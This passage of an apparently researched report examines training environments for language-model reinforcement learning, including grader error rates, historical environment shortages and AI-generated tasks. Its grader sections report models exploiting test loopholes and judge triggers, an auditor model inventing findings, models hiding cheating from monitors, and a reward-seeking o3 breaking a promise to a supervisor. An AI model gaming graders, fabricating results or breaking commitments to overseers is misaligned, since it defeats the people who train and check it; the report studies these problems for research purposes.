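*RLVE* presents its environments as much cheaper than DeepMath but does not estimate the cost of its researchers' labour. If each environment took eight hours of work at $100 an hour, all 400 would have cost $320,000. The environments' advantage in scores also depends on the model. In *RLVE*'s own experiment, they beat DeepMath by about two points. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, they were ahead by 2.4 points on the larger model but behind by 1.3 on the smaller one.

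Fully generated environments can be far cheaper. Wang and colleagues' cost about 57 cents each in AI model fees, so the price of one $1,000 expert task would buy about 1,750. Even if most were useless, the collection might still be better value, as long as the rest taught the same skills. Quality varies widely among cheap collections. Two AI reviewers judged that bugs blocked 12% to 14% of the tasks in a sample of Wang and colleagues' environments, but 47% to 57% of those in EnvScaler. This may help explain why EnvScaler did worse on two of the three benchmarks.

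### From mathematics to other subjects

The same table contains evidence of transfer between subjects. Training on only 7,500 mathematics problems raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro by almost 18 points, nearly as much as training on thousands of environments. The model probably learned to reason for longer and to give its answer in the required form, rather than learning much history or law. Those skills help in any exam, but a model can gain them only once.

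On logic puzzles, the mathematics problems helped much less, while *RLVE*'s environments, which include many such puzzles, doubled the score. In *RLVE*'s comparison with DeepMath, the environments also had a consistent lead in coding and logic but were only about level on the AIME. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, extra coding problems improved coding but not every other subject. Training seems to give a general boost early on, after which gains depend on how closely the practice resembles the test.

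There is still little evidence on whether training models on mathematics and code makes them better at office work, the kind of transfer that matters most commercially. Mercor's experiment tested the reverse, whether training on office work makes models better at command-line tasks.

### What small experiments can't show

Apart from Mercor's, the models in these experiments had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the training runs were short. *RLVE* used 1,100 GPU-hours for its main result, while DeepSeek used about 142,000 for R1's reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues' longest runs generated roughly 600,000 rollouts, compared with more than 100 million in Reflection's.

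Short training runs may understate the value of extra environments. A model that trains briefly may not exhaust even eight adjustable environments, so thousands more would add little. A run a hundred times as long could exhaust all eight. But a leading model has already trained on a broad range of tasks, so one more environment may teach it less than it would teach a small model. The published experiments don't show which effect is larger.

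### A test at larger scale

A laboratory could test whether more environments make models better at other work by training copies of one strong base model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 environments, keeping everything else the same, including the total number of tasks. The training would leave out whole occupations, such as accounting and insurance. People who had not supplied any of the training tasks would then write new tasks in those occupations and grade the models' work on them.

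If environments are the bottleneck, scores in the missing occupations should keep rising up to 10,000 environments, and the benefit should grow when the laboratory repeats the experiment with ten times the compute. If scores flatten after a few hundred environments, buying more would mainly improve the kinds of work the new ones cover. The laboratory could also train each copy on accounting afterwards and count how many tasks it needed to reach a set score. If Amodei is right that breadth makes models fast learners, a broadly trained copy should need far fewer tasks.

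Another pair of runs could compare $10 million of expert tasks with $10 million of generated ones. Three runs at each of the four sizes, with 100,000 GPU-hours per run, would take 1.2 million GPU-hours and cost $2.4 million at $2 an hour. The version with ten times the compute would cost $24 million. Even with the cost of the tasks added, the total would be a small fraction of the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed spending on environments in a year.

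## Whether graders can be trusted, and for which kinds of work

A model that trains on more environments gets better at whatever their graders reward, which may not be the work itself. The scarce part of an environment may therefore be the verifier, rather than the setting or the instructions. That idea fits software and office tasks. Wang and colleagues generated working imitations of shops and travel sites for about 57 cents each, while a Mechanize engineer spends most of a week making a single grader robust and fair. The idea fits mathematics much less well, because comparing a final answer with a known one takes almost no effort, and DePue thinks hard problems are running out.

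### Two kinds of error

A grader can accept bad work, which is a false positive, or reject good work, which is a false negative. Even a low rate of false positives matters on hard tasks, because most attempts fail. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts and gets 2% right. If the grader accepts all 200 right attempts and 3% of the 9,800 wrong ones, which is 294, about 60% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

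In general, if p is the share of attempts that are truly right, f is the share of wrong attempts the grader accepts and r is the share of right attempts it rejects:

share of rewards that go to wrong work = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + (1 − r)p)

With r at zero, this gives:

| Attempts that are truly right | Grader accepts 3% of wrong attempts | Accepts 1% | Accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
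| 10% | 21% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 60% | 33% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 91% | 50% |

A grader that works well on easy tasks can be nearly useless on very hard ones. False positives also undermine the industry's check on difficulty. Buyers want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, partly to screen out impossible tasks, but an impossible task would meet that standard if its grader accepted 3% of wrong attempts.

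The harm from the 294 false rewards depends on what those attempts have in common. If the grader errs at random, a wrong attempt has a 3% chance of being rewarded and a right one is always rewarded, so training still favours right answers on average. But if all 294 use the same trick and the grader always accepts it, training reinforces the trick as strongly as it does right answers. The trick also starts out about one and a half times as common as they are.

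Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors and concluded that this difference matters more than the error rate. For random errors, they describe the strength of the training signal with a single number:

J = 1 − f − r

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and the grader in the example has a J of 0.97. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about which attempts are right, and if J is negative, training makes the model more likely to fail.

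### Measured error rates

The survey collects error rates for several kinds of grader. The rubric error rates are for single criteria and were measured against the judgments of a panel of leading models.

| Grader | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, mathematics (MATH-500) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Rule-based answer checkers, general science | Not given | 42% to 65% |
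| Language-model judge, mathematics (MATH-500) | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a specialised scoring model | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Weak judge with a medical rubric | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak judge with a science rubric | 19.8% | 4.4% |

When rule-based checkers reject good answers, the cause is usually formatting or notation. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Laboratories can prevent many of these errors by configuring the software properly.

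Test suites more often accept bad work. On 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks, an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. This is the share of tasks with a loophole, so it can't be used as f in the formula above. Loopholes still matter for training, because a model that happens to find one is rewarded and becomes more likely to use it again. Writing more tests doesn't always help. When a language model wrote tests to repair such tasks, 62% of those tests rejected the correct fix.

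Computer-checked proofs have a narrower weakness. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. An audit of five collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Researchers got some language-model judges to approve a response that consisted of a single colon. Symbols and stock openings of this kind fooled Llama-3-70B 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. These are old models and current ones may do better, but the survey reports that larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of using several. A panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

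Nearly all these rates were measured on fixed sets of answers, but a model's answers change as it trains. One judge that worked without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. If judges used in training also miss more errors as the model improves, a test at the start of a run will overstate their reliability.

### How much error training can tolerate

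Training can still work when a grader makes many random errors. Researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its MATH-500 score still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when they flipped 30%. In coding experiments with the same J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate), false positives did somewhat more damage than false negatives.

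The Qwen result may be inflated. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so these results may not hold for other models.

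Grader errors that a model can exploit are far more dangerous. In one set of arithmetic tasks, the grader accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the model solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 86% under a correct grader. When the grader instead accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", the model stalled at 64%. It never exploited a trigger that worked only half the time. When a language model acted as the judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model being trained had learned to submit nothing.

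Some grader faults do little harm because the model can't exploit them. Leaky tests in one collection of programming problems raised training scores by eight points but didn't change accuracy on other problems.

Better graders have raised mathematics scores only slightly. A checker called xVerify was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one, but training with it raised scores by 0.8 points. A combination of rules and a model judge added 2.3 points and took 26% more training time. So the verifier probably isn't what limits progress on mathematics problems with short answers.

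### Closing the loopholes

Builders protect graders from reward hacking mainly by revising them repeatedly. They let strong models attempt a task, read the attempts that passed, close any loopholes they find and check that legitimate solutions still pass. A founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Robustness was still a top priority for their interviewees in January 2026, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

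*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes a good example of such revision. Rosu and Wang trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other AI models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for how alarming its findings were, and then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. In these trials the model learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and pick the better one, and this method was harder to exploit. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because the model otherwise raised too many false alarms. The final version scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0.

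Gupta and Joshi describe an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another study, stricter graders for tool-using models cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing honest success. Repairs to judges are less complete. After researchers trained a judge to resist the tricks they knew about, a new search found others that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

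Punishing a model for cheating can also backfire, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. The method also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

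Models vary in how readily they learn to cheat. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often found and exploited loopholes without being told to. But EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which used about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit, reports that Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. A laboratory therefore can't assume a grader is safe just because one model failed to break it.

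Each stronger model may find loopholes in graders that worked for earlier models, which limits the supply of usable tasks. Reflection had to remove tasks during its run for this reason. Suppose a new model finds loopholes in 5% of a million tasks, and each takes an engineer four hours to fix. At $100 an hour, the repairs would cost $20 million. A company that spends $1 billion on environments could afford that. It could also discard any task worth less than the $400 repair, but finding the loopholes may be harder than paying to fix them.

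### Models that learn what graders want

A model could also develop a general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Unlike reward hacking, reward-seeking may produce good behaviour as long as the grader rewards it.

That makes the habit hard to detect, so Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and papers about what graders and users prefer, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents, graders prefer single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy tends to use the style its documents attribute to graders, graders' preferences influence the model more than users' preferences do.

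They applied this test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. How the versions ranked those three against one another changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

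They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed graders reward finishing the task | Broke it when it believed graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any fake documents. It may already have assumed that graders cared most about finished tasks.

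The method also worked on models with known habits. After Redwood Research trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points. However, vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to replicate the o3 result by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is probably a much smaller model than o3 with a much shorter reinforcement learning run, so the habit may take more training to appear, or it may depend on the environments.

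In theory, more varied training could make this worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start.

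Training on more environments favors habits that help in all of them. Suppose a company splits 100,000 rollouts evenly across its environments. With 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one gets 10,000 rollouts of practice. With 1,000 environments it gets 100, while a habit that helps everywhere still gets all 100,000. The company doesn't have to reward the general habit directly. In the toy experiments of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait spread whenever it tended to accompany good actions, even though the reward didn't depend on the trait.

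This complicates the case for more environments. Barnett and colleagues want thousands of them so that models will learn habits that work everywhere, and guessing what the grader wants is one such habit. Careful reading and checking one's own work are others, so variety won't necessarily do more harm than good. Reward-seeking probably has its biggest advantage where graders are flawed, because honest work scores lower than it should. A company that adds thousands of environments with weak graders could therefore make its model better at both the work and cheating. Fixing the graders later may not remove the habit, because a reward-seeking model and an honest one can get the same score from a perfect grader.

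### Work with no clean check

For work that has no single right result, graders usually rely on rubrics. The score is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight.

A rubric for a report on why a server went down might give 5 points for the right cause, 2 for quoting the relevant logs, 2 for proposing a fix and 1 for clear writing. A polished report that names the wrong cause can then earn 5 points out of 10, the same as a one-line report that names the right one. Making the cause worth 15 points would lower the polished report's score to 25% and raise the other's to 75%. But if no attempt in a group found the cause, training would still reinforce the most polished wrong report. Under a pass-or-fail check on the cause, every attempt in that group would fail and the model would learn nothing from it, which might be better.

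A rubric's quality depends on its source material. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model scored 35.9 on the medical test HealthBench after training on rubrics written with a reference answer, and 32.0 after training on rubrics written without one. Leaving out some criteria did limited harm, but reversing them cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9.

Even a good judge can't make up for a bad rubric. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly awarded credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. The trained model learned to satisfy the criteria, but its answers apparently became worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

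A judge's biases are another weak point. Researchers planted eight biases in judges, and models learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor guide to how well it trains models. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialised scoring models, but it trained better models.

By late 2026, developers had taken reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code. Mercor's tasks cover consulting, banking and law. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues built realistic situations in health, science and education and trained models on traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. Some researchers have dropped the judge and reward a model according to the probability it assigns to a reference answer after reasoning, though someone still has to write that answer. On general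 questions, one such method ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model judge and 61% for rule-based grading.

Progress is slower where quality depends on judgement or on what happens later. A researcher told Barber and Denain that some programs that pass the tests are much better designed than others, but the tests can't detect this. METR's staff had models design AI evaluations for them and found none useful, and it is hard to see what rubric would have taught the models to do better. The evidence on graders is also thin for long tasks that use tools, where much of the money goes. Gupta and Joshi found audits of graders for these tasks but no study of how the graders' errors affect training.

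### Testing whether the verifier is the limit

Laboratories probably already keep records of why they reject candidate tasks. If they reject most of them because of faulty graders, and few because the tasks are too easy or the software doesn't run, graders are the hard part to produce. Laboratories could also have experts regrade a sample of attempts throughout a training run. If the training score kept rising while the experts' score stalled, more compute and more tasks with the same kind of grader would be a poor investment.

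An experiment could directly compare the value of better graders with that of more tasks. A laboratory would train two copies of one model on the same 1,000 office tasks with equal compute, with a cheap judge grading one copy and human experts grading the other. A third copy would train on 2,000 tasks with the cheap judge. If each task had 16 attempts and each attempt took 15 minutes to grade, the experts would need 4,000 hours, which would cost $400,000 at $100 an hour. Other experts would then grade all three copies on new tasks. If the expert-graded copy improved much more than the one with twice as many tasks, the verifier would be the limiting factor for that kind of work. If doubling the tasks helped more, the laboratory should buy tasks. If neither made much difference, the limit is probably compute, the training method or the base model.

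## Earlier shortages of training environments, 2013 to 2023

Between 2013 and 2023, researchers who trained agents to play games or control simulated robots ran short of suitable environments several times. Each time, they found a new source within a few years and then ran into a different limit. Most of these agents were small neural networks that began with no knowledge of the world, so this history is only a partial guide to training language models.

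### Atari games as shared tests

In the early 2010s, researchers who wanted to show that a learning method was general had few varied problems to test it on. They often designed the problems themselves, which could bias the results. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) took its test problems from the Atari 2600, a 1977 games console with over 500 original games.

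The Arcade Learning Environment runs an Atari 2600 game in an emulator, shows the agent each screen and lets it choose among 18 joystick actions. The reward is the change in the game's score, so the game's makers had already built most of the verifier. The emulator could run 100 times as fast as the console. At that speed, 5,000 five-minute games, or 417 hours of play, would take about four hours.

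Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their methods on five games and tested them on 50 others picked at random. Learning agents beat simple strategies, such as pressing buttons at random, in 40 of the 55 games. One method did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the new ones. In Tennis, no learning agent beat an agent that avoided losing points by never serving.

Once researchers had enough games, the lack of variety within each game became a problem, because an agent that meets nearly the same situations every time can do well by memorising moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that researchers had also come to test agents on these games in many different ways, which made results hard to compare.

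### Gym and Universe

Other collections of environments followed, each with its own software. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) put Atari games, simulated robots, a small version of Go and other tasks behind one interface. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns what the agent can now see, a reward and whether the attempt is over. A researcher could therefore try one method on many tasks without rewriting it for each.

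Gym made environments easier to share, but Brockman and colleagues worried that without a hidden test set, researchers would tune their methods to the public tasks. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) later described a lack of standardisation as still a frequent obstacle to research.

In December 2016, OpenAI tried to greatly increase the supply of environments with *Universe*, which let an agent use almost any program as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The first release had about a thousand environments, including browser games, 80 small web tasks and the video game GTA V. OpenAI had also obtained permission from companies such as Microsoft and Valve to use their games.

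Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, wrote in *OpenAI reveals its Universe, DeepMind figures out catastrophic forgetting* (2016) that AI's "new strategic battleground is about environments and computation, rather than static datasets". He thought a research group's ability to obtain or create many rich environments had become the key to progress.

Programs were much easier to find than reward functions. OpenAI had looked through more than 30,000 Flash browser games and thought about ten times as many existed. It released 1,000 of them, but only 100 had a reward function. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI had to train a neural network to read the score off the screen. The agents also had to cope with network delays and play in real time, which was slower than playing in the Atari emulator.

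An agent could learn the simple game Pong in about an hour and beat people at a sped-up version. But on some web tasks, agents that learned by trial and error rarely found a reward, so OpenAI had to train them to copy human demonstrations.

OpenAI dropped Universe. Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on its web agent, explained why in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said the project came "way too early" because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets too few rewards to learn from, and the agent needed the knowledge a language model gets from pretraining. The essay *The Second Half* gives the same explanation and adds that OpenAI's agents did not transfer what they learned in one domain to another.

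With the same environment and verifier, an agent's prior knowledge can determine whether it learns anything. Suppose a web task takes ten correct clicks in a row, with 20 things to click on each time. An agent that clicks at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. An agent that already understands the page well enough to click correctly 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of its attempts, which is enough to learn from.

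OpenAI later returned to web tasks with language models. The Decoder reports that the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent was codenamed "World of Bits 2", after the web tasks OpenAI had worked on in 2016 and 2017.

### How many levels an agent needs

Researchers could get more variety by having a program generate new levels of a game. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents for the same number of steps on anywhere from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, then tested them on new levels.

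| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 93% | 76% | 98% | 91% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 84% | 98% | 97% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

When trained on 100 levels, both agents mastered those levels but failed a third of new ones. With 8,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on, and an unlimited supply raised its success rate by only about one percentage point. In this game, the deeper network did as well on new levels after training on 2,000 as the simple network did after training on about two million.

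The number of levels an agent needed also depended on the game. In a maze game from the same study, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 to reach 98%. Some changes to training, such as covering random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles, reduced the number of levels needed. Meta later used a similar technique, adding irrelevant details to text environments.

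*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games. Agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game to do about as well on new levels as on the training levels. Larger networks again generalised better.

They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, as in many older games. The agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be learning the game. When the levels came in random order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

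Generated levels solved the shortage of variety within a game, but people still had to design each game and decide how its levels could vary. These tests also covered only new levels of a familiar game, which is a much weaker kind of transfer than learning a new game faster. If a generator picks levels at random, many of them may be too easy or too hard for a particular agent.

### Algorithms that design the training

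Two projects tried to automate the choice of what an agent should practise next. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that an algorithm invented as it went along. POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes random changes to existing courses, such as wider gaps or taller stumps. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counts as a success, and it prefers courses that differ from earlier ones.
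2. It trains each walker on its own course.
3. It tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces any walker that does worse than a newcomer.

Without the third step, in which copies of walkers moved between courses, POET solved none of the hardest class of courses. In one run, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. When POET returned the copy to flat ground, the copy learned to walk better there too and scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training.

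Walkers trained from scratch on three of POET's hard courses scored at most 40, because they learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. Walkers trained on a planned series of increasingly hard courses, with as much training as POET used, succeeded on many of the easier targets but fell well short on the hardest. Each POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

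POET's next limit was the range of courses its designers allowed. It could change five features of the terrain, each up to a fixed maximum, and Wang and colleagues noted that it could eventually "max out" the difficulty. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), acknowledged that the original had not solved the old problem of balancing creativity with optimisation.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tackled a problem that buyers of environments still have, which is how to tell a hard task from an impossible one. If an algorithm gets a reward whenever the agent fails, it will build mazes with no way out. Their method, PAIRED, trains a maze designer and two maze solvers, the protagonist and the antagonist. The designer's reward is

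regret = antagonist's best score − protagonist's average score

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, where both solvers score 0, or for a very easy one, where both score 1. If the antagonist solves the maze and the protagonist succeeds in one attempt out of four, the designer gets 0.75, the difference between their scores. Its reward is therefore highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist usually fails.

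The researchers then tested PAIRED's protagonist on difficult human-designed mazes. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither, and those trained by a designer rewarded only when they failed solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts. With PAIRED, a person still had to specify what the designer could change, and the designer got no reward for a solvable maze if neither the protagonist nor the antagonist could solve it.

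### XLand and the adaptive agent

DeepMind tried to generate whole games as well as levels. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world for up to three players. A program varied the landscape and objects and wrote goals by combining simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" and "be near a yellow sphere". The simulation recorded where everything was, so it could check any goal automatically.

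After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag it had not trained on. Earning some reward is a low bar, but about 30 more minutes of training on a new task could improve its score dramatically, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. Training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work well enough, so the program kept changing the mixture as the agents improved.

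*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand to more than 10^40 possible tasks and trained an agent, AdA, to learn within a task. Some rules were hidden, such as one that replaced two objects with a third when they touched. AdA got several tries of 10 to 40 seconds each and could remember earlier ones, so it could experiment first and then use what it had found. Its weights did not change during a test.

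AdA adapted to new tasks designed by people within minutes, about as fast as trained human players. This is the best evidence from the period that broad training can produce a fast learner, an idea Amodei and Mechanize apply to language models. But broad training was not enough on its own, because an agent with a simpler kind of memory failed to adapt. Most randomly chosen tasks were also too hard or too easy to be useful, so the training program had to select tasks of suitable difficulty.

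All of AdA's tasks also used the same controls and much the same physics. Its generator could produce 10^40 tasks about coloured objects but none about spreadsheets or insurance claims, so the next limit was moving from the simulated world to work that people want done.

### What carries over to language models

This history gives some support to doubts that environments are the real bottleneck. Clark's 2016 claim was very similar to today's, yet the next big advance came from pretraining on text, a static dataset. Universe offered a thousand environments, but agents could not use most of them. A sceptic could say that the industry is repeating the mistake by paying for tasks when it needs better learning methods.

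This comparison is weaker than it looks because today's models already succeed at some of the tasks they train on. Universe's web agents needed a language model's knowledge before more tasks could help them. Today's models have that knowledge, so extra environments can help them much more than they helped agents in 2016. Clark may have correctly predicted what agents would need but expected them to need it too early.

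Pretraining also means that the number of environments needed in earlier work does not carry over to language models. CoinRun's agents had to learn from the screen what a gap or an obstacle was, which helps explain why they needed thousands of levels. A language model in the *SCALER* experiments got most of its improvement from eight environments, though some of that was probably from learning to reason for longer. The shape of CoinRun's curves is a better guide. Adding levels of one game eventually brought little further improvement, so a laboratory that already has thousands of similar tasks would probably gain more from a new kind.

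Of the lessons from this period, the one about task difficulty is the most applicable today. POET, PAIRED and XLand all had to find tasks that an agent could nearly do, and laboratories now use pass rates to find such tasks. *RLVE* applies this approach directly to language models, using puzzles with adjustable difficulty.

The biggest difference is in grading. CoinRun, PAIRED and POET could each use one simple rule to score every level, maze or course, and XLand's program could check any goal it generated. New tasks therefore required little more than computing power. Mechanize's coding tasks each need a carefully built grader, and a legal memo or a business plan has no built-in score. Universe is the closest precedent for this work because it used real software made for other purposes, and nine in ten of its Flash games had no usable reward.

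Earlier environment generators could only recombine what their designers had put into them. Language models can draw on everything they have read to propose situations, which may remove that limit, but a person or program still has to check the results. The earlier shortages therefore suggest that supply will grow quickly where one rule can grade an unlimited number of tasks, as in puzzles and much of mathematics. They are a poor guide to how long a shortage will last in law, management or research, where a new task often needs a new grader.

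## Whether AI can build its own training environments

A shortage of environments would matter much less if language models could build them. Models already write the software, instructions and grader for a practice task, often for a few dollars or less. It is still unclear how many of these tasks work, whether training on them helps with anything else, and how much work people still have to do.

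### Problems made by rule and tasks made from old code

The simplest method is to generate problems by rule, as *RLVE* does. For example, a program can multiply two large primes and give the model the product to factor, so the correct answer is known in advance. People wrote *RLVE*'s generators, but *SCALER* used a language model to build its generators from contest problems.

Mining code repositories for past fixes gives more realistic tasks, but getting old code to run is slow, and Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours on 11 projects. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, split the work of building tasks among three AI agents. The first reads a project's files and installs supporting software until the code runs. The second writes tests for a past code change and revises them until they fail on the old code and pass on the new. The third describes the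 problem, including anything the tests require, without revealing the fix.

Zhao and colleagues got 100,000 tasks from 6 million past changes, or about one for every 60. They saved computing time by building at most ten setups per project and trying each remaining change in the nearest one. Liang and colleagues also shared setups among changes made around the same time, and processed 102,582 candidates in 30 hours. Both groups used fixes that people had already written.

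An agent can also make a task by breaking code that works. It might delete a function or undo an old improvement, and the project's existing tests then show whether a repair succeeds. Because this needs no record of a real bug, one repository can supply many tasks. Alibaba's Qwen team made about 800,000 tasks by planting bugs.

### Websites rebuilt as code

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent build copies of real websites from screenshots. The agent writes the pages, the program behind them and a database, then uses the copy in a browser and fixes the bugs it finds. It also writes commands that give the grader direct access to the database, while the model being trained sees only the pages.

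In one task on a copy of an apartment site, the model must find the name and price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. It has to search and sort the listings in the browser, while the grader gets the answer from a single database query.

Each website copy cost $3.60 on average and took 83.5 minutes, including writing roughly 50 tasks, so a task cost about 7 cents. SemiAnalysis put the market price of a simple website copy at about $20,000, though a vendor's copy may be far more faithful. The agent failed on 39 of 136 sites, most often because it left the setup incomplete.

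Some researchers use a language model to simulate a website instead of coding one. The model predicts what would appear after each click. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy of about 99% per step in some structured text environments. If errors were independent, only about 61% of 50-step attempts would be error-free at that rate.

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Code handles ordinary clicks, and the simulator calls a language model only when an action, such as placing an order, changes stored data. A program checks the proposed change before accepting it. This method was almost as accurate as having a model simulate every step (96.3% against 97.1%) and used 83% fewer tokens.

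### One model that sets and solves its own tasks

DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against itself, with only the rules as input. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, applied the idea to software. One model plays two roles:

1. As the bug-maker, the model explores a working repository, finds out how to run its tests and breaks something. It also removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
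2. A program checks that the tests pass on the original code, that enough of them fail on the broken code, and that every changed file contributes to the bug.
3. As the solver, the model gets the broken code and the missing tests, which take the place of a bug report. It makes several attempts at a repair.
4. Both roles earn rewards, and training updates the weights they share. A failed repair can become the starting point for a new, more tangled bug.

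The bug-maker's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a bug that either all attempts or none of them fix. Otherwise, it is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of attempts that fix the bug. The reward is therefore 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds, but only 0.1 if half do.

This might seem to favour bugs that are almost impossible, but those too often defeat every attempt. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the average reward for a valid bug is

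1 − 1.8 × [p + (1 − p)^G]

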